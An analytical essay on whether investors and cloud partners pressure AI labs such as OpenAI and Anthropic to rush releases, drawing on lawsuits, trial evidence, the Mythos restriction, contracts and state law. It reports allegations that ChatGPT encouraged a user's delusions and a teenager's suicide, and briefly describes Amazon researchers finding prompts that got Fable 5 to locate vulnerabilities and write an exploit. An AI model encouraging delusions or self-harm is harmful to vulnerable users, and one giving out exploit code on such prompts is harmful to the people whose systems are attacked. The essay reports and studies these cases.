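Several people have since sued OpenAI over harms they attribute to GPT-4o, and some also accuse its investors. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, his parents allege that certain investors "directed or pressured OpenAI to accelerate the deployment of GPT-4o", knowing this would cut safety testing short. This is the most direct public accusation that an investor rushed the release of an OpenAI model.

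The complaint lists the investors only as "John Doe Investors 1-10" and gives their names as unknown. Plaintiffs in California often sue placeholder defendants so they can add names after seeing the other side's documents. The Raines' lawyers may already have evidence of investor pressure or may only hope to find some.

Jay Edelson, the lead lawyer in that case, named Microsoft in another suit in December 2025. He represents the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly encouraged his delusions about her. The estate accuses Microsoft of approving GPT-4o's release "despite knowing safety testing had been truncated" (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025, *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’*). According to *OpenAI, Microsoft, Sam Altman sued for wrongful death in murder-suicide case* (Axios, 2025), the estate alleges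 that Microsoft reviewed the model and signed off on it. Microsoft did not immediately respond to either outlet, and OpenAI's statement did not address the merits.

A partner that approves a rushed launch has failed to slow it down, which matters for safety, but it may not have asked for the rush or helped choose the date. If the allegation is true, it would also mean that Microsoft was still reviewing OpenAI's models in May 2024, later than the Deployment Safety Board reviews that witnesses described at Musk's trial. Even the estate attributes the hurry to competition with Google, alleging that OpenAI compressed months of testing into a week "to beat Google to market by one day".

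The suits that followed in 2026 concern the same launch. In March, Rita Chesterton, who says ChatGPT drove her into a psychotic episode, accused both OpenAI and Microsoft of rushing to market. Redmond (2026) reports in *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms* that Microsoft is represented on the joint safety board and that it declined to comment. In June, Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) described Microsoft as powering OpenAI's operations but did not name it as a defendant. Florida's suit, also from June, alleges that OpenAI moved GPT-4o's launch forward to the day before a rival's release, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. The Florida Attorney General accuses OpenAI more generally of trading users' safety for a higher market value, which would benefit any investor, whether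 or not one had asked for it.

The evidence that partners or investors wanted OpenAI to move faster varies a good deal in kind.

| Evidence | Type | What the partner or investor wanted | Effect on a launch date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadella's texts, January 2023 | Messages from the time | ChatGPT subscriptions "sooner" | None visible; sales began slightly late |
| Altman's email, February 2021 | Message from the time | Not stated; Altman offered quick returns | None known |
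| Murati on the $100 million target | Notes from the time, with sworn testimony | Revenue before the next investment | None known for any model |
| Suleyman's complaint, 2024 | Anonymous report | Faster delivery of technology to Microsoft | Did not concern a public launch |
| The Raines' complaint | Unproven allegation | An earlier GPT-4o, according to the family | Alleged, with no investor named |
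| The Adams estate's complaint | Unproven allegation | Not stated; Microsoft allegedly approved GPT-4o | Alleges approval, not a request |
| Microsoft's earnings from OpenAI's sales | Inference | Presumably more sales, sooner | Cannot show one |

The messages and sworn testimony are about money, and only unproven allegations connect an investor to the date of a particular model. In the Bing launch, Microsoft hurried its own product and OpenAI urged it to slow down, so the launch isn't evidence that an investor pushed a lab to release a model sooner.

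### Amazon, Google and Anthropic

Nothing comparable to Nadella's texts has surfaced about Anthropic. Journalists and regulators have written about its partnerships with Amazon and Google, but they have not reported either company asking for an earlier Claude release.

Amazon may have had a reason to ask Anthropic for a faster launch, because it needed a good model for its voice assistant, Alexa. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Amazon would base a new paid version of Alexa mainly on Anthropic's Claude, after Amazon's own models had struggled, and planned to launch it that October. Amazon introduced Alexa+ on February 26, 2025, two days after Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

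Those dates are weak evidence that Amazon asked for a faster launch. Amazon had first shown a redesigned Alexa in September 2023, and no engineering team rebuilds a voice assistant around a new model in two days. If Amazon wanted the new model for Alexa, it would have needed early access, and a partner that can build with a model before its release has less reason to care when the public gets it.

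The one reported case in which Amazon affected the availability of a Claude model involved a shutdown rather than a faster launch. Andy Jassy's conversations with US officials in June 2026 reportedly led to the order that made Anthropic switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Google's interests are more mixed than Amazon's or Microsoft's were in 2023. It profits from Claude through its Anthropic shares and its cloud business, but a better Claude also takes customers from Gemini, so Google could sometimes prefer Anthropic to launch models more slowly.

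### What the Musk trial can and cannot show

A nine-person jury in Oakland rejected Musk's claims on May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation. It found that he had missed a three-year deadline for suing and did not rule on the merits, according to Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk said he would appeal, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026).

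Musk had accused Microsoft of helping OpenAI's leaders breach the charitable trust on which they founded it. The jury decided only the question of timing, so the case produced no finding on how much Microsoft influenced OpenAI.

Musk's lawyers chose their exhibits to show that Microsoft had drawn OpenAI away from its mission, so they had good reason to include a text in which Nadella favours charging customers sooner and to leave out any in which he told Altman to take his time. The selection probably makes Microsoft look pushier than it was.

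Musk's lawyers would very likely have used a message in which Nadella told Altman to release a model before its tests were finished, so the absence of one from the exhibits is some evidence that Nadella sent none. But they could use only what they had obtained, and people often make delicate requests by phone. On the morning after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, for example, Nadella texted him, "Call when done. I have one idea," without describing the idea.

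Some invented numbers show how much less one can learn from silence about Anthropic. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that a partner once asked a lab in writing to speed up a model's release. If litigation had an even chance of exposing the message, its failure to appear should lower the estimate to about 18%:

(0.30 × 0.50) ÷ (0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70) ≈ 0.18

No lawsuit has made Anthropic's messages with Amazon and Google public in this way. If a message between them had only a 2% chance of becoming public, the same calculation would barely change the estimate, leaving it at just under 30%. The contracts add little evidence, because the companies redacted the terms most likely to reveal a deadline.

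### Competition as the other explanation

In most accounts of OpenAI's rushed launches, the pressure came from a competitor. OpenAI launched GPT-4o the day before Google was due to hold its annual developer conference on May 14, 2024. Fortune's *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’* (2025) reports that in December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT after Google's Gemini 3 had done well, and that Google had declared its own over ChatGPT three years earlier. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days after Altman's declaration.

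An OpenAI executive denied that the code red had determined the week of the launch, although it looks like a hurried answer to a rival. She said the company had been building GPT-5.2 for many months. Outside customers had been testing it for several weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI GPT-5.2 launch aims to silence concerns it is falling behind Google* (2025) pointed out that this would mean OpenAI had finished the model before Altman sent his memo. The executive had an interest in making the launch look orderly, but the testing dates support her account. The short gap between the memo and the launch is not enough to show that one caused the other.

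#### Labs without an outside cloud partner

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do most of their computing in data centres owned by their own corporate groups, so an outside hyperscaler can do little to hurry their releases. If they also release models before their safety work is complete, pressure from a compute partner is not needed to explain why OpenAI does.

There is some evidence that partners ask for faster launches. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a safety document for it only weeks later. xAI launched Grok 4 that July without a safety report and did not publish one until August. Competitors' researchers criticised xAI at the time for the missing report, though a late document does not prove that the testing was late. By contrast, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta postponed Behemoth, its largest Llama 4 model, in 2025 because its engineers were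 struggling to improve it enough.

The behaviour of Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta can't show how OpenAI would act if nobody else had a stake in its launches. These labs have an owner instead of an outside partner, and an owner has more power over them. Managers of Google Search, who work for the same company as DeepMind, can press it for a model much as Microsoft might press OpenAI. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg can choose the launch dates at xAI and Meta themselves.

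#### What partner pressure would look like

Comparing one lab's practices over time may be more useful. OpenAI reportedly spent six months testing GPT-4, when Microsoft was its only cloud supplier and OpenAI had few serious rivals. It spent a week on GPT-4o's catastrophic-risk tests in 2024, and in 2025 it gave some testers only days. By then Microsoft had lost its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing, and several competitors had models about as good as OpenAI's. Testing became shorter as OpenAI depended less on Microsoft and faced more competition, the opposite of what one would expect if Microsoft had been the main cause of the haste.

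This comparison is suggestive at best, because the six months covered all of OpenAI's safety work on GPT-4, while the week covered only one set of evaluations. Automation must also account for some of the change. OpenAI needed much more money in 2025 than in 2022, so it may have felt more pressure from investors as a group even as it relied less on Microsoft.

Launch dates could provide another test of whether competition or partners drive the timing. If competition does, launches at every lab should fall just before or after rivals' announcements. If partners do, launches should fall before funding deadlines and the partners' own events, mostly at labs that rely heavily on one partner, and the pattern should fade after a contract becomes less restrictive. A lab under pressure from its partner might also rush the models that the partner sells and take longer over the rest.

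One date can fit both explanations. GPT-4o came out a day before Google's conference and eight days before Build, Microsoft's developer conference. Such coincidences are common. Suppose a partner has two large events and four quarter-ends a year, and an analyst counts any launch in the two weeks before each. If these two-week periods don't overlap, they cover 84 days, or 23% of the year. About two of eight launches would fall inside them by chance, and five or more would do so only about 2% of the time. The analyst would therefore need a strong pattern over many launches, but OpenAI and Microsoft have rewritten their contract so often that few launches have taken place under the same terms.

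Competition and partner pressure are also hard to separate because each adds to the other. OpenAI's lawyers argued at Musk's trial that it had to restructure to compete in an expensive race with Google DeepMind, so competition was part of the reason it needed Microsoft's money and consent. Microsoft had invested in 2019 partly because it was worried about Google. If both companies wanted to release GPT-4o before Google's conference, Microsoft would not have needed to ask, and the court evidence would contain no such request.

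## What allows a lab to refuse or delay

In April 2022, while Microsoft was preparing to invest another $10 billion in OpenAI, Nadella wrote in an internal email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM and OpenAI to become the next Microsoft. Musk's lawyers presented the email at the 2026 trial, GeekWire reported. IBM launched its personal computer in 1981 with an operating system from Microsoft, then a small supplier. Microsoft kept the right to sell the software to other manufacturers. Those manufacturers' cheaper machines took most of IBM's market, and Microsoft became more valuable than IBM.

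Nadella testified that Microsoft could not build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, so backing OpenAI meant taking scarce machines from its own AI teams. He called this "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI". A partner in that position can't easily punish a lab for a late model, because cutting the lab off would mean losing the model too.

### What the partners would lose

Much of the cloud companies' expected growth comes from two customers, OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft told investors in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion commercial backlog, which is business contracted but not yet delivered. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730.4 billion of signed AI computing contracts for OpenAI and $671.5 billion for Anthropic, compared with $70.9 billion for the next largest buyer, Microsoft.

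Amazon's contracts with the two labs total $248 billion, slightly more than AWS's reported backlog of $244 billion at the end of 2025. Anthropic's $121.3 billion minimum with Google is about half of Google Cloud's backlog at that date. Both backlogs have grown since, so the labs' current shares are probably lower than these comparisons suggest. Still, either company would find it hard to explain to its shareholders why it had driven away such a large customer.

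The partners also need the labs' models for their own products. Microsoft announced that Claude Fable 5 would power agents in GitHub Copilot, its programming assistant, even though Microsoft has its own models and a licence to OpenAI's. Amazon has another reason to avoid a damaging dispute with Anthropic, since its holdings in the company were worth $238.7 billion in September.

Computing contracts bind a lab but also protect it. If Amazon withheld promised capacity to punish Anthropic for delaying a model, that could be a breach serious enough to let Anthropic cancel, and Amazon could lose whatever remained of a $110 billion commitment. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI has the same protection because, according to AIStockWire, no public document gives the cancellation terms for $688 billion of its contracts.

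This dependence deters large threats better than small ones. A partner could still offer less generous terms in the next contract, or give spare chips to another customer, without breaching the current contract or losing the lab as a customer.

Microsoft's position now also looks more like IBM's. Since April 2026 OpenAI has been free to sell all its products through Microsoft's competitors, much as Microsoft once sold its operating system to IBM's competitors. But Microsoft kept a licence through 2032 and a large stake in OpenAI, so it would share in OpenAI's success even if OpenAI outgrew it.

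### More suppliers, but no smaller bill

A lab with one supplier could lose all its computing in a dispute, while a lab with four equal suppliers would lose a quarter. If the second lab normally used half its machines for research, it could halve the computing it uses for research and keep serving every customer. This works only if the lab can move its models between different chips, which Anthropic has spent years making possible, and if the other suppliers keep delivering.

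The SpaceX deal shows that this kind of independence is easy to overrate. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) raised the company's score for "compute independence" from 5.0 to 8.0 after the deal became public, on the grounds that a contracted cost is easier to analyse than a changing market price. Predictable costs help investors make forecasts, but SpaceX is still a competitor that can leave the deal on 90 days' notice.

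A cloud partner's threat to withhold money is weaker when a lab can raise it from other investors. Anthropic's Series H round in May raised $65 billion, according to Particle News' *Anthropic signs 12 preliminary US datacenter leases totaling over 1 GW*. Hyperscalers supplied only $15 billion, and investors with no cloud business to protect supplied the other $50 billion, more than three quarters of the round.

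#### Anthropic Direct

Anthropic is also trying to rent fewer machines from its competitors. Under a strategy called Anthropic Direct, outside companies find the land and power and manage the data centres, and Anthropic leases the computing equipment. Forlini reported that the rent comes to $125.2 billion over five years, excluding interest, and that Anthropic expects Direct to account for a growing share of its spending on compute.

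Macquarie (2026) announced one such arrangement in August. Funds managed by the Australian investment company will join GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, in a business called Theseus Infrastructure, which will build data centres and lease them to Anthropic under long-term agreements. A landlord of this kind is mainly interested in rent, since it has no chatbot to promote and no marketplace where it needs to offer the next Claude model on launch day.

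Google may remain involved even when Anthropic leases its own data centres. In June, Particle News reported that Anthropic was discussing having Google guarantee its payments on some of these leases, though Google had not confirmed any commitment. Anthropic also planned to use more of Google's TPU chips at the new sites. If Google does guarantee the leases, Anthropic will rely more on Google's credit, even as it relies less on Google's cloud.

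The leases also don't reduce what Anthropic owes in total. Its commitments of about $900.9 billion include an estimated $451.2 billion for leases signed but not started by September 30, according to AIStockWire. A lab that owes $10 billion a year to each of three suppliers needs as much revenue as one that owes $30 billion a year to a single supplier. Spreading the contracts protects a lab against pressure from any one supplier, but it doesn't help a lab that has to launch a model because it is short of cash.

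### Anthropic's restriction of Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic kept its most capable model off general sale, and within three weeks Amazon and Google had promised the company up to $65 billion. This appears to be the best evidence that a lab can delay a release without losing its partners.

Anthropic announced on April 7 that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. Because attackers could use the same skill, Anthropic did not plan to make the model generally available. Instead, it offered the model to organisations that maintain important software, so they could fix the flaws in that software first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, including AWS, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other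 organisations that received access.

| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| March | A data leak revealed that Mythos existed |
| April 7 | Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to selected organisations only |
| April 20 | Amazon invested $5bn and promised up to $20bn more |
| April 24 | Google invested $10bn and promised up to $30bn more |
| June 9 | Anthropic put Fable 5, built on the same underlying model as Mythos 5, on general sale |
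| June 12 | A US government order led Anthropic to switch both models off |
| July 1 | Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 |

PYMNTS's *Google Doubles Down on Anthropic With New $40 Billion Investment* gives the dates and amounts of the two investments. Both companies had seen the model Anthropic was holding back, and many of the Glasswing partners had been using it for several weeks before April 7.

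#### Whether computing capacity was the real reason

Anthropic said it restricted Mythos purely for safety. *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026) recounts that by May sceptics were suggesting the company could not have handled the demand. They had some evidence. The Information quoted a draft blog post, accidentally made public, in which Anthropic called Mythos "very expensive" to serve and said it would have to make the model "much more efficient before any general release". Claude was already suffering outages as demand outgrew Anthropic's servers.

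The prices fit this account. After using up their free credits, Glasswing members would pay $25 for each million tokens (fragments of words) they sent to Mythos Preview and $125 for each million it produced. Fable 5 cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). At that spring's Opus prices of $5 and $25, Fable 5 would have cost $10 and $50, less than half the preview's price. Anthropic had probably found a cheaper way to run the model by June, and it had also begun renting machines from SpaceX.

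A shortage of chips does not explain the safeguards Anthropic put on Fable 5 before selling it. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before launch. It also set its filters to block many harmless requests, knowing that this would frustrate customers. If it had only needed to limit demand, it could have raised the price or rationed access. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) quotes Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, as saying the company released Fable 5 when it did because it had become more confident in its guardrails. The article also notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed for its stock-market listing just over a week earlier, which gave it a commercial reason to have a new model on sale.

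Safety and capacity probably both mattered. The safeguards and chip supply improved during the same two months, so the June date doesn't show which one Anthropic was waiting for.

#### Independence, or a delay the partners did not mind

The shortage also limited the revenue Anthropic lost by delaying Mythos. If a group of chips earns $100 an hour running an existing model and would earn $120 running a new one, switching adds only $20 an hour. Launching the new model on idle chips would add the full $120. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter even though Mythos stayed off general sale for nine weeks of it, so Google's revenue targets were very unlikely to have been in danger.

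Amazon and Google also had little reason to object. Both were using Mythos and could offer it to approved customers through their clouds. They were buying shares at less than half the price other investors were offering, so walking away over a nine-week wait would have been foolish. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) describes the restriction as a joint policy: "Anthropic and AWS are taking a deliberately cautious approach to release".

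The episode is therefore better evidence that the partners did not mind this delay than that Anthropic could have defied them. It also shows that a lab with enough demand can hold back its best model for about two months and still raise a great deal of money. To learn whether Anthropic could resist real pressure, we would need a case in which the delay lasted much longer, Anthropic had idle machines and the partners could not use the model in the meantime.

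In July 2025 Altman delayed an open-weight model that had already been delayed once, saying OpenAI needed more time for safety tests. This delay, too, cost OpenAI's partners little. Anyone would be able to run the model without paying OpenAI, so Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue gave it almost no reason to object.

### When partners want the lab to wait

A cloud partner sometimes has more reason to be careful than the lab. The partner sells to banks, hospitals and governments, which may leave if they stop trusting it. It may also have more money than the lab, which makes it a more attractive target for lawsuits.

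*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If neither the lab nor its insurers could pay for the damage, the victims would probably seek compensation from the companies that had hosted and sold the model. The estate of Suzanne Adams has already sued Microsoft for allegedly approving GPT-4o. The suit could encourage partners to review models more carefully, but it could also convince their lawyers that not reviewing them at all is safer.

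The clearest documented case of a cloud company holding back a lab's model on its own platform involves xAI's Grok 4. In July 2025, as Microsoft was preparing to offer the model on Azure, xAI's chatbot posted pro-Hitler messages on X. Microsoft spent the month looking for weaknesses in Grok 4, and one source called the early results "very ugly", according to Dataconomy's *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview* (2025). At first, Microsoft offered the model only to a small group of customers. It later opened the model to all customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft adds Grok 4 to Azure AI Foundry following cautious trials*.

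Microsoft could delay Grok 4 only on Azure, and xAI was already selling it elsewhere. Microsoft also had far less at stake in xAI than in OpenAI, whose models it usually offered on the day they came out. It may have been less willing to delay a model that its own products needed.

#### Amazon's warning about Fable 5

Amazon played a part in the June shutdown of Fable 5. Its researchers had found prompts that made the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Amazon's CEO, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with officials, and the Commerce Department imposed export controls the next day.

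Nolan (2026) reported in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that it was unclear whether Amazon had run the tests on its own initiative, though a source told Politico that the government had asked for Amazon's feedback. The article contains no account of Jassy asking for the model's withdrawal. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said Amodei had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A source familiar with Anthropic said the company had 90 minutes to withdraw Fable 5 and no earlier notice of a national security threat.

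Anthropic later found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. The company has an interest in making the problem look small, but US government researchers who tested the safeguards agreed that they were very strong. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but causes more mistaken refusals.

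If Sacks's account is right, Anthropic could refuse the government's request, which implies it could have refused the same request from Amazon. It could not refuse an export control. Using an export control to hurt a competitor would have been expensive for Amazon, since the order also stopped AWS from selling Fable 5 and Amazon owned a large stake in Anthropic. Amazon was more likely worried about the model, or answering a government that is also a major customer.

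#### Caution about something else

Partners may worry about different problems than the lab does. Anthropic keeps customers' requests to Fable 5, and the model's answers, for at least 30 days to look for misuse. Microsoft restricted its employees' use of the model while its lawyers reviewed this policy, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns*. At the time, Microsoft was selling Fable 5 to Azure customers. Microsoft was worried about confidential information, and the easiest way for Anthropic to satisfy it would have been to stop retaining the data, which would have removed a safety measure.

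### Who inside a lab can stop a release

Partners may have little influence over a release if whoever decides on it does not have to consider them. OpenAI and Anthropic have approached this differently.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. In October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, made this power a condition of not opposing the company's restructuring. The committee belongs to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the business. On safety and security questions, the directors of the business may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns.

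Under that last condition, if Microsoft or Amazon argued that a safety delay would reduce the value of its shares, the directors would have to disregard the argument. A director who acted on it would risk trouble with two attorneys general.

The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, sits on the foundation's board but is only an observer on the business's board. He told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask for a release to be delayed until OpenAI had dealt with a risk, but he would not say whether it had ever halted one. The committee depends on OpenAI's managers for information, as the directors who dismissed Altman did.

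Anthropic has no publicly known body with a specific power to halt a release. It told investors that, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance their financial interests against its stated purpose and the interests of people it affects. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust could replace directors who launch models recklessly, but usually too late to stop the launch. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He thinks it resembles a good governance body more than an AI safety body.

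In practice, Anthropic's executives make the decision, rather than Amazon or Google, whose shares carry almost no votes. Safety therefore depends on what the executives want. Mowshowitz also read the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would slow frontier model development only as part of an industry-wide effort. If he is right, competition may do more than any partner to limit Anthropic's willingness to delay.

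#### Anthropic's scaling policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it takes as its models become more capable, once gave those executives a firmer basis for refusing. The first version, from September 2023, committed Anthropic to pausing development if its models became more capable than it could safely manage. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* reports that version 3.0, published in February 2026, replaced this commitment with safety goals that Anthropic grades itself on. Time magazine reported that Anthropic kept a narrower promise to delay if its leaders thought both that it was ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

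The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that a negotiator can gain by being unable to give way. Amazon has little reason to press Amodei to launch a model if a public rule requires Anthropic to pause, but it has a reason to try if he can decide either way. The new policy gives Anthropic more freedom to decide, including to launch under pressure from Amazon.

Two months after making this change, Anthropic held Mythos back. It wrote in the model's system card, its published safety report, that the policy had not required the restriction, so its executives were willing to delay without a rule. But that delay did the business little harm, and a rule would be most useful when a delay would hurt it more.

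Anthropic may soon have to apply a different part of the policy. Rijo found a new warning in Anthropic's November prospectus that the company "may imminently meet" the policy's definition of AI dramatically accelerating progress. Meeting it would bring extra safety requirements, which could slow releases while Anthropic's computing bills are rising.

### Whether the law gives a lab an excuse

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish and comply with a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 1, 2027. Neither law mentions cloud partners, but if a partner presses a lab to release a model, a legal duty gives the lab a stronger reason to refuse or delay than a voluntary promise does.

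Suppose OpenAI has committed in its framework to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons before releasing it, and Microsoft wants a launch before the tests are finished. OpenAI can reply that launching early would break California's SB 53. Courts generally will not enforce a contract by making a company break the law, and Microsoft's lawyers would not want a written record of the request. SB 53 also protects employees who report certain serious dangers, so OpenAI could not be sure the launch would stay secret.

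A lab writes its own framework, so the framework gives it a strong excuse to refuse or delay a release only if the lab has made firm commitments. If it promises only to "consider" test results, it can still launch when the results are bad. It can also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The fines for violations are small. The maximum is $1 million per violation in California and $1 million for a first violation in New York, which a popular model could earn in an hour or two.

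SB 53 also mainly covers catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of damage. A lab could not easily use it to justify delaying a model that might worsen some users' delusions, the sort of harm alleged in the lawsuits over GPT-4o. An early version of New York's bill would have given labs a much stronger reason to refuse by banning the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but lawmakers dropped the ban.

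### A contract term for safety delays

No public contract between a lab and a compute partner excuses a milestone missed because the lab delayed a release for safety. The redacted passages could contain such a term, but both sides would have good reason to advertise it, and neither has.

Ordinary contract terms would probably not excuse a lab that chose to delay a release. Many contracts have a force majeure clause, which excuses a company when something outside its control prevents it from meeting its obligations. The government order that stopped sales of Fable 5 might qualify, but a lab's own decision to spend two more months testing almost certainly would not.

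A safety term could move the whole period over which the partner measures revenue. Take again the lab with a target of $1.2 billion for the calendar year, which earns $80 million a month from existing models and misses the target if it launches a new one, worth another $40 million a month, in September instead of July. If the contract moves the period back by the two months of the delay, it runs from March to the end of February and includes six months of the new model's sales:

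12 × $80 million + 6 × $40 million = $1.2 billion

The lab then meets the target exactly, as it would have with a July launch. It receives its money two months later, and the partner can earn interest on it in the meantime. Giving the lab two extra months to reach the same total would be too generous, because it would have fourteen months to earn what it had promised in twelve.

The harder problem is that a lab with disappointing sales might claim to be delaying a model for safety when the model was merely unfinished. The contract could require the lab's safety committee to identify the test the model had failed, and an outside evaluator to confirm the result. It could also limit the extension to, say, six months, after which the two companies would have to renegotiate. Drug development contracts often extend deadlines in a similar way when a regulator halts a trial.

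A minimum-spend commitment is harder to adjust, because the supplier has already paid for the machines. The lab could perhaps defer some of the payment to the end of the contract, with interest. Most labs could afford the interest on a short deferral, but a supplier that has borrowed heavily to build its data centres might not be able to wait for the money.
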